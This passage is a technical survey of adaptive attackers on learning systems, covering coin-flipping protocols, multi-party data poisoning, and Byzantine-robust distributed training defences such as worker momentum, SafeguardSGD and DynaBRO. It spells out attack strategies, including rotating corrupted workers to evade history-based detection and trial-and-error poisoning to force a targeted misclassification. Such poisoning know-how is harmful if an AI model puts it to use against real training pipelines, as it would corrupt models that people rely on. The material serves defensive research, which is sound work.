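The damage an attacker can do to a bandit learner that chooses at random depends heavily on whether the attacker sees each choice before acting. A simpler example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 1,000 parties settle a yes-or-no question by drawing one party at random and letting it decide. An attacker who controls 100 parties from the start controls the decision 10% of the time. An attacker who can wait for the draw and then corrupt the chosen party controls the decision every time, with a budget of one.

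The whole advantage comes from seeing the result of the draw. An attacker who swapped its 100 parties for 100 others before every draw would still control the decider only 10% of the time. The attacker also needs a delay between the draw and the decision. If all parties had to submit their decisions before the draw, the attacker would learn the winner's name too late to change that party's decision.

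### Coin-flipping with corrupted parties

In collective coin-flipping, n parties try to produce a random bit while an attacker corrupts some of them to control the result. Ben-Or and Linial introduced the standard full-information model in 1985. All parties communicate over one broadcast channel, so the attacker sees every message. The attacker also has unlimited computing power, so encryption does not help. The honest parties' only advantage is that each can generate random numbers that stay secret until it announces them. A protocol withstands an attack if each outcome still has at least some constant probability.

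In this model, a fixed attacker can base its parties' messages on everything that has happened so far, including the honest parties' messages in the current round. Comparing it with an adaptive attacker therefore measures only what an attacker gains by choosing its targets late.

Boppana and Narayanan found a protocol that withstands fixed attackers who corrupt any constant share of the parties below one half, and no protocol can withstand more. If parties may send messages longer than one bit, about log\* n rounds are enough to withstand a constant share of corrupted parties. Here log\* n is the number of times one has to take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1, which is 5 for a million parties. Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2025) show in *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* that such protocols need at least about log\* n rounds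 when messages are one bit long. The best known one-bit protocols take more, on the order of log n.

Goldwasser, Tauman Kalai and Park (2015) point out in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* that nearly all multi-round coin-flipping protocols first elect a leader, who then flips the coin. An adaptive attacker can corrupt the leader after the election.

A majority vote avoids this weakness. Each party broadcasts a random bit, and the more common bit wins. With 10,000 parties, the number of ones typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so an attacker who makes 200 fixed parties always send 1 gets an outcome of 1 about 98% of the time. Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol does better than majority against adaptive attackers. Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved this up to logarithmic factors in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020). They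 showed that in any protocol with n parties and any number of rounds, an attacker can force one of the two outcomes almost every time by adaptively corrupting about √n parties.

| Protocol | Fixed corruptions for near-certain control | Adaptive corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| One decider, drawn fairly | Almost n | 1 |
| Majority vote | About √n | About √n |
| Best protocol against fixed attackers | About n/2 | At most about √n |

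Adaptivity therefore helps an attacker greatly in protocols where one party ends up with all the influence, but only slightly in those where every party has the same small influence throughout.

The theorem concerns very large n. For the simplest protocols it covers, the proof bounds the average number of corruptions by √n(1 + (log log n)³), with logarithms to base 2. This bound is about 53% of the parties when there are 10,000 of them and about 0.015% when there are a trillion.

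### Why about √n corruptions are enough

Let q be the probability that the final bit will be 1 if all remaining parties are honest. It starts at 1/2, changes with every message, and ends at 0 or 1. Suppose each party speaks once, and no message can lower q by more than 1/√n. Let v_i be the variance of the change that message i would cause if its sender were honest, and ε the failure probability the attacker accepts. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

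1. Before message i, it computes v_i from what the parties have said so far.
2. It corrupts the next speaker with probability √v_i/ε³, or 1/(ε³√n) if that is larger.
3. A corrupted speaker chooses among the messages an honest one might send, but favours those that raise q.

The size of the tilt in step 3 makes the average increase in q from message i equal to v_i/ε³. Since q cannot rise by more than 1 in total,

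$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \frac{v_i}{\varepsilon^3}\right]\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i v_i\right]\le\varepsilon^3.$$

The honest randomness in the attacked run therefore has variance at most ε³, so by Chebyshev's inequality it moves q by ε or more with probability at most ε. A smaller move cannot take q from 1/2 to 0, and the attacker only pushes q upwards, so q almost always ends at 1.

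Parties that speak many times are harder to exploit. A protocol might ignore a party whose bits look suspicious, such as a long run of ones, so an attacker who altered them too much would lose its influence. Haitner and Karidi-Heller avoid this by altering each message only slightly. Attackers in federated learning face the same tradeoff between doing damage and looking normal.

If large downward jumps in q are common, the attacker uses those to force a 0 instead. The protocol therefore determines which outcome the attacker can force, so an attacker who wants a loan approved may be able to force only a rejection. For example, suppose each of the n parties sends 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, and the result is 1 only if everyone sends 1, which happens about 37% of the time. One corrupted party can force a 0, but an attacker who controls half the parties can raise the chance of a 1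 only to about 61%, because the other half must still all send 1.

### Seeing the message before corrupting it

An ordinary adaptive attacker cannot change a message that a party has already sent. The strong adaptive attacker, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, can read a round's honest messages and then replace some of them.

The strong adaptive attacker overcomes the obstacle in the last example by waiting to see who is about to send a 0 and changing those messages. On average there is only one such message, and a budget of five is enough to change them all in about 99.9% of runs.

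In the majority vote with 10,000 parties, the gain is smaller. A strong adaptive attacker corrupts only parties that were about to send 0, so 100 corruptions have the same effect as 200 chosen in advance. It also sees exactly how many votes it is short, so it uses only about 20 corruptions on average.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no one-round protocol withstands more than √n strong adaptive corruptions, up to logarithmic factors, however long the messages are. They also considered symmetric one-round protocols, in which it doesn't matter who sent which message. If such a protocol withstands t adaptive corruptions, another symmetric one-round protocol withstands a constant fraction of t strong adaptive corruptions.

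### From coins to training data

Training on data from several sources resembles a coin-flipping protocol. The sources are the parties, their data are the messages, and the protocol's output bit indicates whether the finished model has some property the attacker wants, such as rejecting a particular loan applicant. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) gives three reasons why earlier coin-flipping attacks do not carry over directly: they take too long to compute, handle only yes-or-no outcomes, and completely replace the corrupted parties' messages, which might look suspicious.

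The 2019 version of this work, *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* by Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, gives a bound that applies to any learning method. The attacker controls k of m sources, and μ is the probability of the unwanted property without an attack. An attacker can raise it to at least

$$\mu^{\,1-pk/m},$$

where p limits how far the data from a corrupted source may depart from its honest distribution, and p = 1 means no limit. With half the sources and p = 1, a 1% chance becomes at least 10%. With a tenth of the sources, it becomes at least 1.6%.

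The simplest form of the attack works by trial and error. When a corrupted source has to supply an example, the attacker draws a correctly labeled one that the source could honestly have sent, then simulates the rest of the training with made-up honest data. If the simulated model has the unwanted property, the attacker submits the example. Otherwise, the attacker draws another.

For p = 1, a short argument gives the exponent. Let f_i be the probability of the property after i examples. Choosing example i by trial and error multiplies the probability of each possible choice by f_i/f_{i−1}. In a run that ends with the property, these factors multiply to 1/μ over all examples. An attacker who controls a random share k/m of the examples multiplies the probability of such a run by a geometric mean of (1/μ)^{k/m}, and the arithmetic mean is at least as high. These runs have a total probability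 of μ without the attack, so the attack raises it to at least μ^{1−k/m}.

The attacker must be able to sample data similar to that of the honest sources and run the training procedure. For each example, it needs an average of 1/f simulated training runs, where f is the current probability of the property. If f is 1%, that means 100 runs per example. This counts as efficient in theory and may be practical for a spam filter, but hardly for a large language model.

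This attack corrupts the same sources throughout, and only the content of their data depends on what came before. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave adaptive choice of sources to future work.

### Choosing which examples to replace

Much smaller budgets are enough if the attacker can choose which examples to replace as they arrive. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, consider an attacker who sees the training examples one by one and can replace any of them with another correctly labelled example. If the property the attacker wants has some constant probability without an attack, replacing about √m of m examples can make it almost certain. The attack runs in polynomial time, so a defender can't rely on it being too hard to compute.

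Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, found the best possible order for the number of replacements,

$$O\left(\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{1}{\mu\delta}}\right),$$

where δ is the probability that the attack fails. With a million examples and μ and δ both at 1%, this is about 3,000, apart from a constant. If a million sources each supplied one example, a fixed attacker with 3,000 sources would be guaranteed only an increase from 1% to 1.01%. The comparison is between guarantees, though. Against a learner that works like a majority vote, a fixed attacker would also do well with a few thousand.

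The attacker is strong adaptive because it sees each example before deciding whether to replace it. It also has to use the results of earlier trials to choose later trial datasets. Etesami and colleagues proved that an attacker who fixed all its trial datasets in advance would need exponential time on average.

These attacks are consistent with proofs that some learners tolerate a constant share of poisoned data, because those proofs limit the model's overall error or the error in its parameters. A model might misjudge 2% of applicants in every training run, with different applicants affected each time. An attacker can make sure that a particular applicant is always among them without raising the 2%. But the attack amplifies an existing chance of error, so it cannot affect an applicant whom the model would never misjudge.

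Poisoned examples often come in groups, since one account or company can supply thousands of them. Haitner and Karidi-Heller's result covers coin-flipping protocols in which each party can send many messages, so it also limits how well a learner can resist the adaptive corruption of whole sources. But the attacker can force only one of the two outcomes, which may not be the one it wants.

### When seeing the sample adds little

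Other work finds that an attacker gains little from seeing the data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) compares two attackers with the same budget. The sample-adaptive attacker sees the complete sample before changing it, while the oblivious attacker must decide how to change the distribution before sampling.

For both attackers, changing x to y has a cost ρ(x, y), and the average cost per example may not exceed 1. For example, if each change costs 1/η, they can alter a share η of the data. Changes with infinite cost are forbidden. Let d be the largest number of values that any example could have after the attack, including its original value. When the attacker can only flip a yes-or-no label, or only delete examples, d is 2.

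The defence is simple. Take any algorithm that uses n examples, collect a larger sample of size

$$m=O\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right),$$

and run the algorithm on n of these examples, chosen at random. For any yes-or-no test of the algorithm's output, the sample-adaptive attacker's best chance of passing it then differs by at most ε from the oblivious attacker's best chance against the original algorithm.

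Subsampling breaks up coordinated changes, although it does not reduce the share of corrupted examples. Suppose the clean data are random zeros and ones, and the attacker may change half of them. A sample-adaptive attacker can flip whichever value is rarer, so that all the data are 0 or all are 1. Two examples drawn from the result always agree. No single oblivious attack produces this pattern, but an oblivious attacker who tossed a coin between "all 0" and "all 1" would produce exactly the same pairs. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, a random mixture of oblivious attacks can always closely imitate the sample-adaptive attack. At least one attack in the mixture must do at least as well as the mixture's average, so the sample-adaptive attacker has almost no advantage.

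Because of the factor n⁴, the guarantee requires a very large sample. For an algorithm that uses 100 examples, with d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 480 billion examples, not counting the unknown constant. A much smaller sample may work in practice, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

The theorem is compatible with the √m attacks, because those attacks assume that the data fully determine the model. When a learner subsamples in secret, the model also depends on random numbers the attacker can't see. Suppose the learner draws 1,000 examples from m = 100 million. An attacker who replaces √m = 10,000 examples changes 0.1 of the drawn examples on average, and usually changes none.

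### Why the extra data are sometimes necessary

Some polynomial increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant prove this with the problem of estimating the size of an unknown set from random draws. If the set has a million members, 5,000 draws contain about 12 repeated pairs, and if it has half a million, they contain about 25, so the number of repeats can be used to estimate the size. An attacker who sees the draws can make the two cases look the same by deleting the repeats, which are at most about 0.5% of the sample. An oblivious attacker can't target the repeats because it must choose which members to remove before the draws are made.

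The learner needs close to the square root of the set's size in draws against the oblivious attacker, but close to the full size against the sample-adaptive one. So if n examples are enough against the oblivious attacker, a theorem that covers all tasks must allow the learner at least about n² examples against the sample-adaptive one, up to logarithms. The best exponent is between 2 and 4.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap in a more common task. The learner has to decide whether points in D dimensions are pure noise centred on zero or noise whose centre is at least α away. If the attacker corrupts a share ε of the points and D is very large, the number of points needed is about

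$$\frac{D\varepsilon^3}{\alpha^4}\ \text{(oblivious)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{D\varepsilon^2}{\alpha^4}\ \text{(sample-adaptive)}.$$

To test whether the centre is zero when ε = 1%, a learner needs about 100 times as many points against an attacker who sees the data as against one who doesn't. But the method that needs only the smaller number takes too long to run, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that every efficient method needs the larger number against both attackers. The two attackers are equally powerful when the learner has to estimate the centre.

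The gap between oblivious and adaptive attackers can even be infinite. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a family of distributions that a learner can identify when an oblivious attacker adds points, but not when the attacker sees the sample first. The adaptive attacker takes a sample from one distribution and adds points that make it look like a sample from another. The example requires infinitely many possible data values, so d is infinite and the bound of Blanc and Valiant gives no finite sample size. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which keeps d finite, and the bound depends only on the logarithm of d.

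### The value of choosing the examples

In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) look more closely at the choice of which examples to corrupt, comparing two noise models only for learners that run in polynomial time. In malicious noise, chance determines which examples the attacker may replace, while in nasty noise the attacker chooses them after seeing the whole dataset.

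If the learner must handle any distribution of inputs, choosing which examples to corrupt gives the attacker almost no advantage. Any type of rule that is learnable under malicious noise is also learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error close to the best possible. If the distribution is known, choosing the examples can help the attacker greatly, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. For any number r, some learning problem is solvable when malicious noise affects a share η of the examples, but not when nasty noise affects a share η/r. With r = 100, an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt would need less than a hundredth of the budget to defeat the learner on such a problem.

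This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because the two attackers here can make different changes. A nasty attacker can remove the most informative examples, while a malicious one can change only randomly selected examples. Blanc and Valiant compare attackers that can make the same changes, and they show that malicious noise is equivalent to only adding points.

For many learners, the gap is at most a factor of about two. Adding the same input once with each label does not affect what these learners produce. An attacker can therefore cancel a correct example by adding the same input with the opposite label, so two additions have the same effect as one replacement.

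### Attackers who watch the learner

The attacker in the equivalence theorem sees one sample, changes it once, and never observes the learner's response. The theorem therefore does not cover the bandit attackers, Chameleon, or anyone who adjusts an attack after each retraining.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) shows how subsampling can fail when the attacker sees which items are kept. The learner receives a stream of numbers and keeps each with a fixed probability. The attacker sends 0.5 first. If the learner keeps a number, the attacker sends only higher ones from then on, and if not, only lower ones, each time choosing the middle of the remaining range. For example, if the learner keeps only the second and fourth of the first five numbers, the stream is 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.34375, and the kept numbers are the two smallest. The same pattern holds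 for the whole stream, so with a sampling rate of 10%, the median of the sample lies at about the 5th percentile of the stream.

The attack needs one more binary digit for every number it sends, so ordinary data types soon stop it. For a learner that keeps k numbers, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a sample of size

$$k\ge\frac{2\left(\ln|R|+\ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is safe against any such attacker, where R is the collection of ranges whose frequencies the sample should reproduce to within ε, and δ is the failure probability. To estimate the median of 64-bit numbers with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the learner needs about 9,900 numbers, however long the stream is. Against an attacker who cannot watch, it would need several times fewer, constants aside.

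*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) shows that a bounded sample is enough exactly when R has a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner that predicts labels one at a time, when some range in R fits all the labels. The same condition determines whether online learning is possible, and the survey *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) describes proving a sample-size bound in this setting as equivalent to proving a regret bound.

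Whether a subsample protects a learner therefore depends on when the attacker finds out which records it contains. Suppose a learner has a million records and trains on 1,000 of them, and the attacker can change 10,000. If the draw is secret, about 10 of the 1,000 are corrupt on average. If the learner announces the draw while the attacker can still change records, the attacker can corrupt all 1,000 and have 9,000 changes left, just as it could corrupt the single decider after the draw. A learner that retrains on the same subsample in every round may reveal it more slowly, since the attacker can see from each new model which changes had an effect. Drawing a new subsample each round would make that information out of date.

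## Defences that must cope with a changing set of corrupted workers

In distributed training, the server often judges workers by their behaviour in earlier rounds. An attacker who changes which workers to corrupt can make that record misleading.

In each round, every worker computes a gradient of the shared model's loss on a random batch of data, and the server combines these gradients to update the model. A Byzantine worker may send anything in place of its gradient. Robust aggregation rules such as the median and Krum can miss small errors that add up over many rounds.

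### Why the server needs a memory

Honest gradients differ because the batches are random. Byzantine workers can hide in this noise by sending gradients that are slightly wrong, always in the same direction. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) tested such an attack with 10 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. The Byzantine workers shifted the average gradient by 0.3 standard deviations. With Krum or either of two kinds of median, the model classified 21–22% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 91.7% when trained on honest gradients alone.

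No rule that uses only one round at a time can solve this. Suppose 20 honest workers each send 10 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise. The true average is 1, and about two workers per round send 10. Now suppose honest workers always send 0 and two Byzantine workers always send 10. The true average is 0, but a typical round looks the same. A server without memory must treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one wrong. A server that keeps records would detect that the same two workers send 10 every time.

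Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove a general version of this. For any method that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds, there is a training problem on which its expected error stays at least of order

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where δ is the share of Byzantine workers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. More rounds do not reduce this error. The result covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and most other well-known rules.

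### Two ways to use history

The standard remedy is worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient g, worker i sends a running average

$$m_i\leftarrow\beta m_i+(1-\beta)g_i,$$

which covers roughly the last 1/(1−β) gradients. Random noise mostly cancels out in this average, while a constant bias remains. At β = 0.99, the noise falls to about 7% of its original standard deviation, so a bias of 0.3 standard deviations is now more than four times as large as the noise. The robust rule can then detect it.

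Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient falls at a rate of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}$$

after T rounds with n workers. With 20 workers, 2 of them Byzantine, training takes about three times as many rounds as without an attack, ignoring constants. The proof needs 1−β to shrink roughly as 1/√T, so longer training requires a longer memory. It also assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout.

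SafeguardSGD, by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, instead removes suspicious workers. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a short and a long window and removes any worker whose sum is too far from a typical one. Over t rounds, random noise makes an honest worker's sum drift by about √t standard deviations, while a bias of 0.3 standard deviations per round makes a Byzantine worker's sum drift by 0.3t. The honest sum has therefore drifted by about 10 standard deviations after 100 rounds and 20 after 400, compared with 30 and 120 for the Byzantine sum. In the experiment with four Byzantine workers, SafeguardSGD reached 91.75% accuracy. The best attack designed against it avoided detection but lowered accuracy only to about 89%.

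An attacker can evade a limit on each worker's sum by switching to other workers before the sum crosses it. If the limit were 30 standard deviations, the attacker could use one pair of workers for 90 rounds, then another pair, and so on. Once it has used six of ten pairs, most workers have drifted in the same direction, so the untouched workers are the outliers.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) applies SafeguardSGD with windows of 10 and 30 rounds and explicitly assumes that the malicious client stays the same. The server evicted this client after 28 rounds at the weakest attack strength that led to eviction, and after 10 rounds at a much higher strength. An attacker who used the lower strength and switched clients every 20 rounds would probably have escaped eviction.

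SafeguardSGD can partly cope with a changing set of corrupted workers. The server can readmit all workers at regular intervals and restart its sums, which allows honest and Byzantine workers to swap roles between windows. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reset every six passes through the training data, and accuracy remained good. But an attacker can also switch to different workers between resets.

### Turning momentum against the server

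Suppose an attacker corrupts 2 of 20 workers per round and picks a new pair each time. A rule without memory receives at most 2 bad gradients out of 20 in any round. With momentum, 10 workers have contaminated averages after 5 rounds, and 12 do after 6 rounds, which is a majority. At β = 0.9, a contribution still has about 59% of its initial weight five rounds later.

If the attacker keeps cycling through all ten pairs and adds the same false amount v each time, every worker's momentum eventually carries a bias of between 6% and 15% of v. The robust rule then loses its advantage because no clean majority is left. The median bias is about 10% of v, the same as plain averaging of the 20 gradients would give.

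This example assumes that the attacker corrupts the gradients that go into the momentum, for instance by poisoning a worker's data. In the standard scheme, each worker stores its own momentum, so an attacker who only alters messages in transit does not corrupt the stored momentum.

The attacker doesn't need to switch workers every round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) describes an attack on three workers that corrupts one at a time. The attacker switches after a third of the momentum's memory span, or every 33 rounds at β = 0.99. At each takeover, it sends a large false gradient that immediately restores the full bias in that worker's momentum. The bias never falls below 48% of its full size before the attacker returns. On a simple two-parameter problem with β = 0.995, 45 switches in 3,000 rounds were enough to keep the model away from the optimum. A stronger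 attack caused a larger final error, whereas strength made no clear difference when the attacker stayed on the same worker.

#### When no defence can converge

In the example with zeros and tens, if the attacker picks two new workers at random in every round, even complete records look like those of honest but noisy workers. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that their lower bound then applies to every algorithm, so none can converge to the exact optimum.

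The result requires at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers for t rounds, which is 32 for 1,000 rounds, and a server with no other source of information, such as clean data of its own. The 20-worker example has only two Byzantine workers, so the attacker could not imitate the 32% of rounds in which three or more honest workers would send 10. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover this example, although momentum clearly has a problem there. The theorem also concerns the worst-case training problem and proves only that some error remains, which may be tolerable if δσ² is small.

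The attacker needs no feedback for this, since random switching is enough. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, so that a malicious worker can't pretend to be someone else. Registration would not stop an intruder who takes over different registered machines.

### A defence with a short memory

The remaining error is proportional to σ², so the server could reduce it by having each worker average many gradients and send the result. But to make the bias small enough, each worker would need a batch of about T gradients in every round, or about T² in total.

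Dorfman and colleagues get nearly the same effect with far fewer gradients. Their method, DynaBRO, uses a technique called multi-level Monte Carlo:

1. In each round, the server draws a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2^J gradients for the current model.
3. The server applies a robust rule three times: to the workers' first gradients, to their averages over half the batch, and to their averages over the whole batch. The results are ĝ⁰, ĝ^{J−1} and ĝ^J.
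4. It updates the model with

$$g=\hat g^{\,0}+2^J\left(\hat g^{\,J}-\hat g^{\,J-1}\right).$$

If 2^J is greater than T, the server uses only ĝ⁰.

For example, at J = 3 each worker computes eight gradients, and the server multiplies the difference between the results for eight and for four by 8. Level J has probability 2^{−J}, which cancels the factor 2^J on average. The differences then add up to a telescoping sum:

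$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g^{\,0}+(\hat g^{\,1}-\hat g^{\,0})+(\hat g^{\,2}-\hat g^{\,1})+\dots\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g^{\,J_{\max}}\right].$$

On average, the update therefore equals the one the server would get from the largest permitted batch, which contains at least T/2 gradients. With T = 1,024, a worker computes at most about 16 gradients per round on average instead of 1,024. The update is somewhat noisier, though, and its variance grows with log T.

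The next table compares how much history each method uses. ByzantineSGD, an earlier method for convex problems, uses all of it. The last column omits constants.

| Method | Length of memory | With T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | T | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^{5/8} | 316 |
| Worker momentum | √T | 100 |
| DynaBRO | log T, on average | 13 |

DynaBRO carries no memory from one round to the next, so an attacker that changes the corrupted set only between rounds gains nothing by doing so, however often it does. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because a round there means one gradient per worker, while DynaBRO needs each worker to stay honest or corrupted for a whole batch.

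#### Switches within a round

Corruption can also change during a batch, for example when only some of a worker's data are poisoned. One false gradient can then distort the difference in step 4, and the server multiplies this distortion by 2^J. A fail-safe filter therefore checks that

$$\|\hat g^{\,J}-\hat g^{\,J-1}\|\le(1+\sqrt2)\,c\,C\,\frac{V}{\sqrt{2^J}},\qquad C=\sqrt{8\ln(16m^2T)}.$$

V is the furthest an honest gradient can be from the true one, m is the number of workers, and c depends on the robust rule. If the difference is too large, the server discards it and uses ĝ⁰ alone.

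This filter could be quite loose in practice, and it mainly prevents extreme distortions. With 20 workers, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.5, it accepts a difference of up to 5.1V at J = 3, although two averages of honest gradients can never differ by more than 2V.

Let s be the number of rounds in which the corrupted set changes during the batch. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient is at most of order

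$$V\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta\gamma}{T}}+V^2\gamma\,\frac{s}{T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. L measures how quickly the gradient can change, Δ is how far the starting loss is above the minimum, and γ depends on the robust rule and the number of workers. The first term matches the rate against a fixed attacker. The second is the cost of switching, and it stays no larger than the first as long as s is at most of order √T. Beyond that point, it grows in proportion to s.

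With all other quantities set to 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.01 without switches, 0.02 with 100 switching rounds and 0.11 with 1,000. If every round contains a switch, the bound is about 1 and does not shrink with more training. The tolerable share of switching rounds falls as training gets longer, from 1% of 10,000 rounds to 0.1% of a million.

The theorem requires that fewer than half of the workers are corrupt at any time, that honest gradients have bounded noise, and that all workers draw from the same data distribution. The last condition rarely holds in federated learning. A second version of DynaBRO works without being given the share of corrupted workers. It converges faster against a fixed attacker when that share is small, but its bound allows fewer switching rounds.

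#### Experiments with two switching strategies

In the first experiment, a model learned to recognise handwritten digits while 8 of 17 workers were Byzantine and sent the negatives of their gradients. A new random set of eight replaced them every K rounds, with K set to 5, 10, 20 or 100, and another test kept the set fixed. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable throughout. Momentum of 0.99, which averages about 100 gradients, failed even at K = 100, while momentum of 0.9 did well at K = 20. With a subtler attack and a different robust rule, momentum of 0.9 performed reasonably even at K = 5.

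The second experiment used photographs and 25 workers. In every round, each worker had a probability p of becoming Byzantine for the next D rounds, and at most 18 workers could be Byzantine at once.

| p | D | Typical share of Byzantine workers | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | About 10% | Momentum of 0.9, slightly |
| 0.01 | 50 | 33–40% | DynaBRO, clearly |
| 0.05 | 10 | 33–40% | DynaBRO, clearly |

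The shares are estimates from p and D. In the last two cases, Byzantine workers were the majority in some rounds, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The results were similar with a maximum of 12.

All methods computed the same total number of gradients. DynaBRO averaged roughly seven per worker per round, so it had fewer rounds and, if the schedule counted each method's own rounds, fewer switches. This favours DynaBRO somewhat. The experiments support the claim that a short memory helps. They don't test the √T limit, which concerns switches within a round, because they left out the fail-safe filter and both strategies appear to change the corrupted set only between rounds.

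### Schedules, random sampling and feedback

Neither strategy involves an attacker who reacts to the training. The next table shows which kinds of switching the theorem and the experiments cover.

| How the attacker picks workers | Theorem for DynaBRO | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| By a preset schedule | Yes | Yes |
| At random | Yes | Yes |
| From the results of earlier rounds | Apparently | No |
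| After seeing the current gradients | Unclear | No |

The proof bounds the error in each round given all earlier rounds, so it should also hold for an attacker who uses earlier results to choose which workers to corrupt next. But an attacker who sees the current round's gradients before choosing could corrupt the workers with the most useful ones. The remaining honest gradients would then no longer be the fair sample that parts of the proof rely on.

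Feedback may lead an attacker to switch less. The bandit attacker of Yao and colleagues soon settled on one pair of clients because attacking through that pair kept succeeding. If the server used a long history of each client's behaviour, a pair would become less useful the longer the attacker used it, so an attacker that learned from experience might learn to rotate between pairs. Testing this would require combining their attack with a defence that uses history. Many recent experiments keep the same corrupted workers throughout, including those in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025). In federated learning, the malicious clients that adapt to a shared model change only what they send.

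When clients are sampled at random, the malicious clients stay the same, but the server hears from different clients each round, and sometimes mostly from malicious ones. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) studies one setting in which 5 of 25 clients are malicious and each client takes part in each round with a probability of 10%. Malicious clients then outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds, and no rule that uses only the current round's messages is reliable in those rounds.

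In Otsuka and colleagues' method, the server keeps the last momentum of every client and combines all 25 each time, so the malicious share stays at 20%. In most settings this gave the highest accuracy, while methods that used only the sampled clients' messages collapsed early in training. The guarantee is much narrower than the experiments suggest. In one of the paper's examples, which has no gradient noise, it holds only if the malicious share is below about 0.2% at this participation rate.

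Stored momentum solves the sampling problem but makes a moving attacker more dangerous. The server keeps a corrupted client's contribution after the attacker has left, and the client can't correct it until the server samples that client again, which takes 10 rounds on average. The contribution persists this way even if the attacker only alters messages in transit.

### Reputation and client selection

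Some servers use each client's history to decide whether to include it. In *Shielding Federated Learning*, Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022) treat this choice as a bandit problem. The server counts how often it has judged each client's updates benign (B) and malicious (M), starting both counts at 1. Each round, it draws a probability for each client from a Beta(B, M) distribution, whose mean is B/(B+M), and includes the client with that probability.

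In an example with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, a server that selected 10 honest clients per round ended up about 5% more accurate than one that selected 10 at random and discarded the malicious updates. Avoiding malicious clients therefore has an advantage over filtering their updates, because no place in the round goes to a client whose update will be discarded.

However, the server never discounts old counts, which helps an attacker who moves between clients. A client with 50 benign updates has B = 51 and M = 1, so the server includes it 98% of the time. If an attacker then takes it over, the server has to catch it 50 times before that figure falls to 50%. The permanent counts also penalise a new client that an attacker corrupts for its first five updates and then abandons. Once the attacker leaves, the server includes the client only one time in seven, and the client needs about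 19 rounds on average to get back to 50%, even if it sends only benign updates. The server still checks each update, so a good reputation does not protect an attack that the server can recognise.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) penalises clients more broadly. If the model gets noticeably worse, the server multiplies the reputation of every client in the previous round by a penalty factor, and successful rounds slowly restore it. Honest clients who share a round with an attacker are therefore less likely to be selected for a while. With a penalty factor of 0.5 and a recovery factor of 1.1, a client needs eight successful rounds to recover from one penalty. An attacker who changes which clients it corrupts can get most of the honest ones penalised.

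*FLARE* (2025) addresses clients that alternate between attacking and behaving well to rebuild trust. Its server tracks each client's behaviour over time and lets reputations decay. The server should restore trust slowly when clients alternate like this, but quickly when an attacker permanently switches to other clients, because the ones left behind are honest again. It usually can't tell which kind of attacker it faces, so any single rate of recovery will work better against one than the other.

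### A server with its own data

The server can avoid relying on history if it can check updates directly. In *Bant* (2025), the sets of honest and Byzantine workers may change every round, and the analysis requires only one honest worker in each round. The server decides how far to trust each worker using the loss on a small trial dataset.

In the example with zeros and tens, such a server could estimate the true average from its own data and check whether it was closer to 0 or to 1. The impossibility result does not apply here because it assumes that the server has no information beyond what the workers send. The protection depends on how well the trial data represent the real task. If a hospital network's trial data came from a single hospital, for example, the server might treat honest updates from hospitals with different patients as suspect, and might miss an attack on a group of patients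 missing from the trial data.

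## Guaranteed limits on the damage an adaptive attacker can do

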